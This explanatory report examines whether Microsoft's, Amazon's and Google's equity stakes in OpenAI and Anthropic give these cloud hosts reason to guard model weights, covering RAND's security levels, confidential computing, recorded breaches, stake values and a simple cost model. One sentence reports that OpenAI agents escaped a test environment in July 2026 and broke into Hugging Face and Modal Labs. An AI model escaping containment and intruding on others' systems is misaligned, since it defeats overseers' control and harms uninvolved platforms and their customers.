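# Cloud companies' equity stakes in frontier AI labs and the incentive to protect model weights

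## Model weights and the cloud companies that hold them

OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, and do much of that work in data centres run by other companies. Three of those companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, also own large stakes in one or both labs. A cloud company whose machines train or run a lab's models is the lab's host, and a host that also holds shares in the lab, or notes convertible into shares, is an investing host. An investing host therefore operates machines that hold the most valuable thing the lab makes, its models' weights. People disagree about whether part-ownership makes the host guard those weights more carefully. The answer also matters to outsiders, because a stolen model can harm people who own no part of either company.

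A model's weights are numbers that a computer adjusts a little at a time during training, until the model predicts its training data well. After that the weights stay fixed, and the model computes every answer by multiplying the user's input by them, layer upon layer. The largest models' weights fill terabytes of storage. They contain what the model learned, and a fairly short program is enough to run the model from them.

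A thief who copies the weights needs little else to use the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, the thief would also need the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together, and computing power to run it, which they put at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. Building an equivalent model from scratch takes training data, algorithms and computing power for training. RAND reported that this computing power cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those prices are for 2023 models, but they show how much more a developer needs to build a model than a thief needs to run a stolen one.

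A lab that serves a model through its own interface can watch for misuse, filter requests and close accounts, but it cannot do this for a copy on someone else's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, discusses this problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It notes that users can remove the safeguards with a little further training, and that nobody can recall the copies. The same is true of a stolen model, though a thief may well prefer to keep the copy private.

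Stealing weights differs from imitating a model through its public interface. In distillation, an imitator sends the model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. In model extraction, an attacker tries to work out the weights from the answers. RAND counts both as ways to lose a model, and the experts it interviewed were very unsure how feasible they are. An imitator usually gets only an approximation and has to pay for some training. The imitator also uses the model as a customer, so the lab can limit or ban its accounts. Locks, guards and server software don't prevent this kind of copying, but they matter a great deal in preventing theft of the weights file.

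### Who controls what in a rented data centre

RAND identified 38 ways to gain access to model weights, in nine categories, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The table sorts some of them by the layer of a rented data centre they target.

| Layer | Who controls it | Some routes of attack on RAND's list |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Host | Break-in, evading door controls, planting a portable device |
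| Data-centre staff | Host | Bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired |
| Chips and servers | Host buys, installs and maintains them; the chipmaker designs them | Compromised equipment, breaking the hardware's own protections |
| Software that separates customers | Host | Flaws that nobody has yet found or patched |
| Accounts and keys | Host runs the system; lab decides who gets access | Exposed credentials, wrong settings, a forgotten second copy |
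| The lab's code and employees | Lab | Outdated software, tampered machine-learning packages, bribed staff |

A cloud company often runs many customers' work on the same physical machine, with software keeping each customer in a separate compartment. If that software fails, one customer can reach another's files. Researchers from the security firm Wiz demonstrated this on Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three platforms that host AI models. According to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), they uploaded malicious models, broke out of their own compartments and moved across the service until they could reach other customers' private models and data. The platforms fixed the flaws. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's co-founder, concluded that containers, the lightweight compartments such services often use, are too weak a barrier between customers. A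 large lab may rent whole clusters to itself, so that it shares little hardware with other customers, but the host still writes and patches the software that manages the machines.

Accounts and keys are the layer where the host and the lab share control. The host builds the login system and often the service that stores encryption keys, while the lab decides which employees and programs may use them. Either careless settings by the lab or a flaw in the host's system can be enough to leak the weights.

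Cloud companies call this division "shared responsibility". In Amazon Web Services' published version, Amazon is responsible for security *of* the cloud, which covers the facilities, hardware, networks and the software that runs the service. The customer is responsible for security *in* the cloud, which covers its own data, applications, settings and decisions about access. The division depends on the product. A customer that rents bare machines has to patch its own operating system. When the host sells a lab's model to its own customers as a ready-made service, as Amazon does through Bedrock, the host operates more of the system and is responsible for securing more of it.

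*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that large hosts already spend heavily on security because clients trust them with sensitive data, in some cases including classified government data, and that a lab renting from them benefits from that scale. Large hosts are still vulnerable, however. RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security include Google and Microsoft. Heim and colleagues added that a host's protections could be ineffective if the lab neglects its own security. Both the host and the lab have to protect the weights, because either a data-centre technician who takes an unencrypted drive or a lab researcher who sells her password could expose them.

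The rule assigns tasks but does not set how much anyone must spend on them, and after a breach each side can blame the other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, a cloud platform for AI work. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that Modal's own systems had no flaw and that the agents got in through a security gap in code a customer was running on Modal's machines. If his account is right, the customer, not Modal, failed to do its part.

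### Weights in use

Encryption protects a lab's weights on disk and while they travel over a network, but a chip needs the decrypted numbers to run the model. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist but are far too slow for models of this size. The weights therefore have to sit decrypted in memory for as long as the model is in service, which for a commercial model means around the clock on a great many machines. In an ordinary set-up, whoever controls a machine at its deepest level can read its memory. In a rented data centre, that is the host or an intruder who has gained the host's powers.

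Confidential computing is the main technical means of keeping a cloud host from reading a lab's weights. The processor sets aside a sealed region, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, and its hardware prevents anything outside, including the host's administration software, from reading the contents. The weights are encrypted, and the lab keeps the decryption key on its own system. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software inside it and signs the hash with a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. The lab's system sends the key only after checking the signature and confirming that the software is the version the lab approved. The weights are readable only inside the enclave, so even a host technician with full administrative rights would see ciphertext or nothing.

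This means the lab has to trust the host much less, but it has to place some trust in the chipmaker. The host still has physical control of the hardware. RAND's list of attacks includes both breaking through hardware protections and the use of side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from a machine's timing, power use or radio emissions. Its experts disagreed sharply about how feasible side-channel attacks are. A bug in the lab's own program inside the enclave can leak the weights, and so can a lab employee with the authority to approve a doctored version of that program. The host also has to cooperate by buying chips that support the feature, offering it at the scale a frontier model needs and accepting any loss of speed and convenience.

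Confidential computing and secure weight modules were presumably still unfinished in July 2026, since experts ranked both among the field's most important tasks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked what the field most needs to do. Confidential computing for weights, code and data came fourth in importance. A tamper-proof secure weight module, which is specialised hardware built to hold weights and resist theft, came eighth. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to labs, and they disclose that other items on the list would benefit its business.

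### A scale for security

"Secure" means little until someone says against whom. RAND's answer has become the common yardstick. After interviewing 32 experts, among them security staff at frontier labs and officials from national security agencies, its researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill:

1. amateurs
2. professional but opportunistic criminals
3. organised cybercrime groups and insiders
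4. leading state cyber services on routine operations
5. the most capable of those services on a top-priority operation

Security Level 1 (SL1) is the protection needed to hold off the first class of attackers, SL2 the second, and so on up to SL5. Each class can do everything the lower classes can.

To decide what each level requires, the experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed at each of the 38 attacks, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5. A defence against an attack generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for all three weaker classes and higher for states, so defences against those eight matter only from SL4 upwards. The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and much less about the strong ones that worry governments most. They broadly agreed that insiders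 are a significant source of risk.

Later documents rely on the scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises developers' published safety frameworks, including Google's, which refers to levels 2, 3 and 4. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the method to the know-how behind models, which is harder to guard than weights because it is spread over code, documents and people's heads, while weights form a single digital artefact. RAND addressed the recommendations in its original report to the AI organisations themselves. A lab that rents its machines can adopt SL4 as a goal, but several of the attacks it would then have to stop target the host's building, hardware and staff.

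### What the public record holds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that no confirmed public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. Its references point to Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The two statements are compatible because both models leaked through people who had received them legitimately, and nobody broke into a lab or its host. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral traced its leak to an employee of a customer with early access.

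The closest case since then appears to be Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers and rents some machines from another cloud provider. It suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the one it discovered on 6 October, intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, reported that Fireworks later said this breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, described the incomplete models as incomplete model weights.

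In the second breach, on 23 October, criminals attacked the outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, according to the company's account in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own workload, which exposed more customer data.

The sources disagree about which breach exposed the weights, which matters because only the second came through a cloud provider. An Inc. Russia article that covers only the cloud-provider breach lists model weights among the compromised data. Bloomberg ties the models to the earlier theft of credentials and quotes the company's findings on that breach directly, so its account is probably more reliable. If Bloomberg is right, the weights were exposed in systems that Fireworks controlled itself. None of these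 accounts names OpenAI or Anthropic as a victim, and a thief may not be able to run the "incomplete models". Fireworks also connected its breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators have seen such attacks run up charges of over $100,000 in a day. For now, these criminals may find it easier to steal access to a model than to steal its weights.

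The small number of publicly known thefts of model weights is weak evidence that the weights are secure. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most well-equipped intruders go undetected for years. A state that had copied a lab's weights would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

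The lab depends on its cloud host for security work it cannot do itself. It can vet its own staff, fix its own code and insist on holding its own encryption keys, but it cannot guard the host's buildings, screen the host's technicians or patch host software it has never seen. The host can do all of these things, but they take money and staff and cause inconvenience. Because a theft would hurt the lab and perhaps the public as well as the host, the host may need an incentive beyond avoiding its own losses to spend enough on security.

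## What the cloud companies own in the labs and sell to them

A cloud host's losses from the theft of a lab's weights would depend on its contracts with the lab. Besides holding shares and notes, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have compute commitments, in which a lab promises to buy a stated amount of computing capacity over several years. They also resell the labs' models to their own customers, and Microsoft has a licence to build OpenAI's models into its products.

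| Host and lab | Host's share of the lab | Value of that share | Lab's compute commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 24% (September 2026), down from about 27% (October 2025) | about $204 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation | $250 billion of Azure capacity, agreed in October 2025 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7% (November 2026); 23.8% if Amazon converted all its notes | about $159 billion at the November 2026 offer price; about $289 billion with all notes converted | at least $110 billion through April 2036 |
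| Google and Anthropic | 13.7% (November 2026) | about $149 billion at the same offer price | $121 billion of Google Cloud through 2033, plus $125–150 billion of Google's AI chips from 2028 |

Anthropic sold shares in its initial public offering at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026). The two Anthropic percentages come from press reports of an amended prospectus. The company filed it before setting that price and enlarging the offering from about 825 million shares to 980 million, so the final percentages are probably a fraction of a point lower. OpenAI has no listed shares, so any value for Microsoft's stake is based on what investors paid in the last funding round.

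### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, completed a recapitalisation in October 2025 that turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and settled how much each investor owned. Microsoft's share was roughly 27%, worth $135 billion according to Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026). In its report for the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft (2026) still put its stake at about 27% "on an as-converted basis", which counts everything exchangeable for shares as if it had already been exchanged. By then Microsoft had invested $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised.

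Microsoft's stake has since fallen to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which drew on TechCrunch's account of a regulatory filing. Microsoft did not explain the drop, but it probably came mostly from OpenAI issuing shares to new investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in February and March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, which would by itself reduce a 27% holding to about 23%. MarketBeat's *Why OpenAI’s IPO Plans Could Be a Massive Win for Microsoft* (2026) valued Microsoft's stake at $228 billion by applying the old percentage to the new valuation. At 24%, the stake is worth about $204 billion, roughly 50% more than after the recapitalisation.

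In the same October 2025 deal, Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI and its position as exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI promised to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. The companies revised the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, but now only up to a cap, and it may work with other cloud companies. TechCrunch reported that the share is 20%, but neither company has publicly confirmed this.

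Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032, though a revision made it non-exclusive. When the companies announced the 2025 terms, they included model weights in the property Microsoft may use. Microsoft can therefore hold OpenAI's weights as a licensee as well as a host, which could make it harder to tell whose copy a thief took.

OpenAI is also one of Microsoft's largest customers. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which was most of its AI business, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. In the following quarter it booked another $10 billion from OpenAI, nearly 11% of its total sales. Infobae noted that Microsoft had not disclosed how much of the $10 billion came from revenue sharing and how much from cloud services.

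### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023, $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, for a total of $13 billion. Much of that money went in as convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares at a price agreed in advance. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), Amazon's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. The public bought shares at $83 each.

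Amazon converted only part of what it could, ending up with 1.92 billion shares, or 14.7% of the company. Converting everything would have given it about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8%, Asianet Newsable reported from the amended prospectus. A 12% ownership cap prevented full conversion, and Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap, according to the prospectus.

Press reports of the filing do not reconcile the 12% cap with Amazon's 14.7% holding. The most likely explanation is that the percentages use different totals. The 14.7% is Amazon's percentage of the shares in issue after the listing. A fully diluted total also includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for instance to employees and noteholders. Amazon has close to 11% of that total and Google nearly 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

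The difference can mislead anyone valuing the stakes. The widely quoted valuation of Anthropic at the offer price, around $1.5 trillion, appears to be based on the fully diluted total. Taking 14.7% of it gives about $220 billion, about $60 billion more than Amazon's shares were worth at that price.

Amazon may have kept the cap to avoid trouble with competition authorities, though that is a guess. Regulators had already examined these partnerships. Verdict's *Amazon boosts investment in AI startup Anthropic with $4bn funding* reported that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had cleared Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in 2024, after finding that the deal did not meet the criteria for a merger investigation. The article also mentioned reports that the US Department of Justice wanted to dissolve Google's partnership with Anthropic as part of a case about online search.

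Google owned 14% of Anthropic in March 2025, according to court documents cited in Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*. Its stake was about 12.6% shortly before the listing, then rose to 13.7% when Google converted notes and bought about $10 billion of new shares. It bought the shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors alongside the public offering, at the same price the public paid.

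Part of that $10 billion had already been promised. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* explained that, under a March 2026 agreement, Google could buy the shares in place of up to $10 billion of the $20 billion in convertible notes that Anthropic could still issue to it. Google's ownership is also capped, at 14.99%, and has not reached that limit.

At the close on 16 November 2026, Amazon was worth $2.79 trillion and Google's parent Alphabet $3.49 trillion. At the offer price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about 5.7% of Amazon's market value, and Google's about 4.3% of Alphabet's.

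Anthropic's purchases from the same two companies are similar in scale to their stakes. It must pay Amazon Web Services (AWS) at least $110 billion through April 2036, even if it does not use the capacity. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, meaning a serious failure to do what the contract requires. Published accounts of the contract do not make clear whether a security failure would qualify.

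The size of the Google commitment differs between versions of the prospectus. The newsletter thezvi, quoting a Wall Street Journal report on the October draft, gave $111 billion for Google Cloud. In November, Infobae gave $121 billion through 2033, plus $125 billion to $150 billion from 2028 for systems built on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The later figure is the better guide. Anthropic would also presumably control more of the security of chips it buys outright than of chips it rents, depending on where it puts them.

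Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers. The customer pays the cloud company, which keeps a commission and passes the rest to Anthropic. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through this channel, according to Clubic. On total revenue of roughly $33 billion, that is about $14.5 billion. The commission gives these cloud companies a reason, separate from any shares they own, to keep customers confident in Anthropic's models.

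### Class N shares

Amazon and Google hold their Anthropic stock as nonvoting Class N shares. These shares have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public buys, so Amazon and Google gain or lose as much per share as public shareholders do. A Class N share becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

The missing vote should take little off the resale price, because the buyer gets an ordinary share that carries a vote. But the host itself can't use its stake to vote for directors. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that Amazon must hold its shares for the next six months to a year, so for now it cannot easily sell them either.

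Even voting shares would not have given the cloud companies control of Anthropic. Its seven founders jointly own a single Class F share with 50.1% of the voting power on ordinary matters. Another class of shares lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public purpose, elect some of the directors. Those directors are due to form a majority of the board. Amazon has no board seat and no right to send an observer. To get Anthropic to change its security practices, it would have to rely on its contracts or on persuasion.

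### Stakes in both labs, and hosts with no known stake

The pairings in the table are not exclusive. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). The October prospectus put the Azure commitment at $31 billion.

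Microsoft recorded a gain of $3.2 billion on its Anthropic stake in the quarter to June 2026, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026), which confirms that it made the investment. Microsoft also joined the private placement, in which seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, leaving $6 billion for Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners. Microsoft's total stake in Anthropic is evidently far smaller than its stake in OpenAI, though its size is not public.

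Amazon promised $50 billion to OpenAI in the funding round of early 2026, but most of the money is subject to conditions. If Amazon paid all of it at the round's $852 billion valuation, it would own nearly 6% of OpenAI. OpenAI also buys capacity from AWS.

Owning stakes in competing labs hedges a cloud company against some losses. If customers left OpenAI for Anthropic after a breach, Microsoft would lose on its OpenAI stake and gain a little on its Anthropic stake. The hedge is much weaker if a thief sells cheap access to a stolen model, because the thief could take customers from both labs.

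Other companies, including Oracle, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda, run AI data centres without any publicly known stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from Nscale through 2033 and from Lambda through 2034. That is more than twice its commitment to Microsoft.

The lack of a known stake is only weak evidence that these companies own nothing. Anthropic's prospectus lists significant shareholders, but it does not individually name investors who hold less than 5% and were not selling shares in the offering. Microsoft's stake is below 5%, and a small stake held by another host could easily go unreported.

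A host without a stake in a lab may still depend heavily on it. Some of Anthropic's suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity. In a warning quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it might receive its computing power late, at a higher price or not at all if that financing became unavailable. A supplier that has borrowed against a contract with Anthropic needs Anthropic to keep paying.

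### What the host loses when the lab loses value

The cloud companies are most directly exposed through their shares. For each dollar that Anthropic's share price falls, Amazon's holding loses about $1.9 billion and Google's about $1.8 billion. A 10% fall from the offer price would take about $16 billion from Amazon's holding and about $15 billion from Google's. Because the stock trades daily, investors would see the loss almost at once, although they might struggle to separate the effect of a theft from that of other news.

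Microsoft would also lose if OpenAI's weights were stolen, but the loss would be harder to see in its accounts. Microsoft's reported income from OpenAI depends on how much it would receive if OpenAI paid out its net assets at their recorded value. Microsoft uses this method because its rights in a liquidation differ from its 24% ownership share. A theft could reduce what investors would pay for OpenAI without changing the recorded value of its assets, so Microsoft might report no loss at first unless it wrote the investment down.

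Beside its standard profit figure, Microsoft publishes an adjusted one that excludes the effect of its OpenAI investments (Microsoft, 2026). A reported loss on those investments would not change adjusted profit, so managers who watch that figure may feel less pressure from a fall in OpenAI's value than the size of the stake suggests.

At Anthropic's prices, convertible notes give their holder very little more protection than shares do. The holder can ask for the loan back instead of taking stock, but repayment is the better choice only if the stock falls below the conversion price. Suppose Amazon holds a note that converts at $5.05. At the offer price of $83, each $5.05 of the loan converts into a share worth $83, and if the price halves, that share is still worth $41.50. Repayment becomes the better choice only if the stock falls below $5.05, which is 94% under the offer price. For notes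 that convert at $2.09, the stock would have to fall more than 97%.

Amazon's remaining notes could become about 1.56 billion shares, worth about $130 billion at the offer price. As loans, all of Amazon's outstanding notes were worth only $6.2 billion, according to the October prospectus. Unless the share price nearly collapses, the notes therefore lose value almost exactly as shares do, and Amazon's exposure is closer to 23.8% of Anthropic than to 14.7%. Counting the notes, a 10% fall in the share price would cost Amazon about $29 billion.

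The notes would matter as debt if Anthropic nearly failed, because lenders are normally repaid before shareholders. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures that thezvi quoted. That would easily repay a few billion dollars of notes. But after a real collapse, other creditors, including the cloud companies themselves, would also want to be paid.

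The cloud companies have also promised money they have not yet paid. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion payable immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Amazon can invest up to $20 billion more, which NDTV Profit described as an option and Infobae as a commitment. If it is an option, Amazon could decline to invest after a damaging theft of model weights and avoid a loss on those shares.

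A compute commitment keeps its full value to the cloud company as long as the lab can pay. If a theft cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth, Anthropic would still owe Amazon $110 billion. The risk is that the lab runs short of money. Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing in all, with more than $70 billion due within 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and a further $450 billion by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Its annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, and its cash could cover a shortfall for a while. But the payments up to 2030 average over $100 billion a year, so Anthropic has to keep growing or raising money to meet them.

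OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion in contracted future revenue in January 2026, or about $280 billion, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*. If a lab defaulted, its host would lose less than the contracted amount, because it would avoid some costs and could rent the machines to someone else. It would lose the profit it had expected, any unpaid bills and the cost of facilities it could not easily fill. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for past business at the end of September 2026. Amazon built its Rainier data-centre campus for Anthropic's models, and might need time to find another tenant of that size.

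Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue falls somewhere between equity and a compute commitment, because payments rise and fall with OpenAI's sales, but only until they reach a total cap. If OpenAI is on course to reach the cap well before 2030, a moderate loss of customers would delay some payments without reducing the total. Otherwise, Microsoft would lose its share of any sales that OpenAI lost to someone who stole its model weights.

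Theft would affect Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models differently, because a thief copies a model without removing it. Microsoft could still run the models in its products exactly as before, but it could lose its advantage over competitors that lack them. That advantage narrowed in April 2026, when the licence became non-exclusive, but a licensed competitor still has to pay OpenAI. A thief would pay only for the machines, so it could charge less. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and kept it for its own use, Microsoft's products would face no new competitor, and the licence would lose little or no value, however much harm the copy did elsewhere.

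## The view that a stake makes the host bear the loss

Cloud contracts commonly limit what a host owes a lab after a breach. Under such a contract, if a thief copies the weights from the data centre of a host that owns no part of the lab, the lab's shareholders bear most of the loss. The host pays limited damages, may lose some customers, and keeps collecting fees for as long as the lab can pay them. It also pays the full cost of guarding the weights, though most of the benefit goes to others. The argument for equity stakes is that a host with shares in the lab bears part of the loss, which gives it a reason to spend more on security.

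*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a paper published by the Bank of Canada, models a similar situation, in which firms spend money to protect themselves and their clients from attack. The clients can't see how much the firms spend, and the firms spend too little. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of security or by shifting the cost of attacks from the clients to the firms. A cloud company's stake in a lab also shifts some of the cost to the company, by private agreement and in proportion to the size of the stake.

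The lab could instead pay the host for better security. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a similar bargain one step further along the supply chain, between the provider of an AI model and the firms that build products on it. The paper assumes that the provider isn't liable for accidents and loses no reputation from them. The provider can still gain from making the model safer, because the firms are willing to pay for the added safety.

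Paying a host for security works less well when the lab can't check the host's work. A lab can confirm that its host has bought chips with sealed memory, but it would struggle to find out how thoroughly the host vets its technicians or how quickly someone follows up an odd entry in an access log. A host that owns shares in the lab loses money from a theft whether or not anyone can prove carelessness, so in theory a stake is most useful where a contract is hard to enforce.

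Nobody seems to have made this argument about AI labs in print. Heim and colleagues come closest, but the incentive they described was the fear of losing customers, not the value of a stake. They mentioned Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with its two main hosts, but their concern about those ties was competition. On security, they suggested that governments might need to impose stronger requirements on hosts.

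An online dispute in November 2025 also came close to this view. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argued that a lab's weights are no safer than its cloud providers make them, and that senior executives at those providers could have the weights taken if they wanted to. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules.) Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company made no exceptions to its security requirements for cloud environments. Max Hodak objected on Twitter that Microsoft would lose far more market value if caught than it could gain. Habryka thought that depended on the chance of getting caught. He estimated a chance of about 6% that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would consider such an attempt worth the risk within a year. Habryka and Hodak argued about reputation and criminal law,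 but neither mentioned the shares that hosts own in labs.

The argument for ownership therefore has to come from two older bodies of economics, one on how much a firm should spend on security and the other on how part-ownership affects a firm's decisions.

### The host's calculation

Suppose the host chooses its security effort, *e*, to make its own total cost as small as possible:

*p*(*e*) × (*sL* + *H*) + *e*

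Here *p*(*e*) is the chance of a theft, which falls as effort *e* rises. *L* is what the lab's owners lose if a theft happens, and *s* is the fraction of the lab the host owns, so *sL* is the loss on the host's shares. *H* is the host's other losses, such as damages and departing customers. The final *e* is the cost of the effort.

The host should keep spending until one more dollar of effort reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. A host with no stake counts only *H* as its loss. A stake adds *sL*, so each dollar of effort saves the host more, and it spends more. A host that owned the whole lab would count *L* + *H*.

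Society would also count the external harm, *X*, which falls on people who neither own nor supply the lab. No shareholding makes the host count *X*, so even a full owner would spend too little on security from the public's point of view. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes the same gap for cyberattacks in general. Because attacks and thefts also harm outsiders, a company can act rationally and still spend less on security than would be best for the country.

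This calculation holds the lab's own security effort fixed. In practice, a lab might do less if it knew its host was spending heavily on security, or it might do more because strong security at the host makes the lab's own staff and code the easier target. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger, and leaving out the lab's response isolates the effect of the stake.

### An illustrative example

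The numbers in this example are invented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public theft, so there is no record to use in estimating how often thefts happen, let alone how much a given sum of money makes them less likely.

Let the chance of theft be *p*(*e*) = 0.05/(1 + *e*), where *e* is effort in units of $100 million. With no effort, the chance is 5%. The first $100 million lowers it to 2.5% and the second to 1.7%, and each further $100 million lowers it by less. Let *L* be $100 billion, a tenth of the value of a $1 trillion company, and let *H* be zero, so that the host can lose only the value of its shares.

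The host's cheapest choice then satisfies 1 + *e* = √(0.05 × *sL*), with *sL* also in units of $100 million. At a stake of 14.7%, Amazon's share of Anthropic after the listing, the host's own loss would be $14.7 billion, or 147 units. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 7.35, whose square root is 2.71, so *e* is 1.71 units, or $171 million. The 23.8% row also counts Amazon's convertible notes.

| Whose losses count | Loss counted | Security effort | Chance of theft |
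|---|---|---|---|
| Host with no stake | $0 | $0 | 5% |
| Host with 14.7% | $14.7 billion | $171 million | 1.8% |
| Host with 23.8% | $23.8 billion | $245 million | 1.4% |
| Full owner | $100 billion | $607 million | 0.7% |
| Society, if total harm is $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $2.1 billion | 0.2% |

The best argument for the stakes is that, on these numbers, the host with 14.7% bears about a seventh of the owners' loss but achieves nearly three-quarters of the reduction in risk that a full owner would. The first few dollars spent on security provide most of the benefit, and a modest stake is enough to make the host spend them.

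In the example, the stake also benefits the public, up to a point. If total harm is $1 trillion, the expected harm with no security effort is $50 billion. With a 14.7% stake, expected harm plus security spending is about $18.6 billion, compared with a lowest achievable total of about $4.4 billion. The stake therefore achieves more than two-thirds of the possible saving, but the chance of theft is still eight times as high as it would be at the lowest total.

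Two of the assumptions make the stake's effect look larger. The first is that *H* is zero. Suppose the host would lose $20 billion in business and reputation after a theft even if it owned no shares. It would spend $216 million with no stake, and a 14.7% stake would add only about $100 million, lowering the chance of theft from 1.6% to 1.2%. The more a host already has to lose, the less its shares add, so the stake's effect depends as much on *H* as on the size of the stake.

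The example also assumes that security is cheap, with $100 million enough to halve the risk of theft. A host whose only loss is on its shares then starts spending once it stands to lose more than $2 billion, which here means a stake of 2%. If halving the risk took $1 billion, the threshold would rise to $20 billion. A host with 14.7% would then spend nothing. One with 23.8% would spend about $91 million and lower the chance of theft only to 4.6%, while a full owner would spend $1.2 billion and lower it to 2.2%. A 14.7% stake would therefore achieve most of the risk reduction of full ownership at the lower cost but none of it at the higher one, and nobody has published figures that show which cost is more realistic.

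### Where the curve comes from

Gordon and Loeb (2002) used a more general form of this curve in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* to work out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. In their formula, the chance that an attack succeeds is *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where *v* is the chance with no extra security, *z* is the money spent, and α and β measure how much protection the money buys. The example above sets α and β to 1, and its 5% combines the chance that somebody attacks with the chance that the attack works. Gordon and Loeb chose the form largely because it is simple, and they didn't fit it to data on breaches.

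Their best-known result is that a firm should spend much less than it expects to lose. For the two families of curves they studied, the right amount never exceeds about 37% of the loss the firm would expect without extra security. With β equal to 1, as in the example, the ceiling is 25%. A full owner facing an expected loss of $5 billion spends $607 million, or 12% of it. A host that spends a small fraction of the value at risk therefore isn't necessarily careless, and a low security budget would be poor evidence that its stake hadn't influenced it. The 37% figure depends on the shape of the curve, and loosening one of their assumptions can justify spending as much as the whole expected loss.

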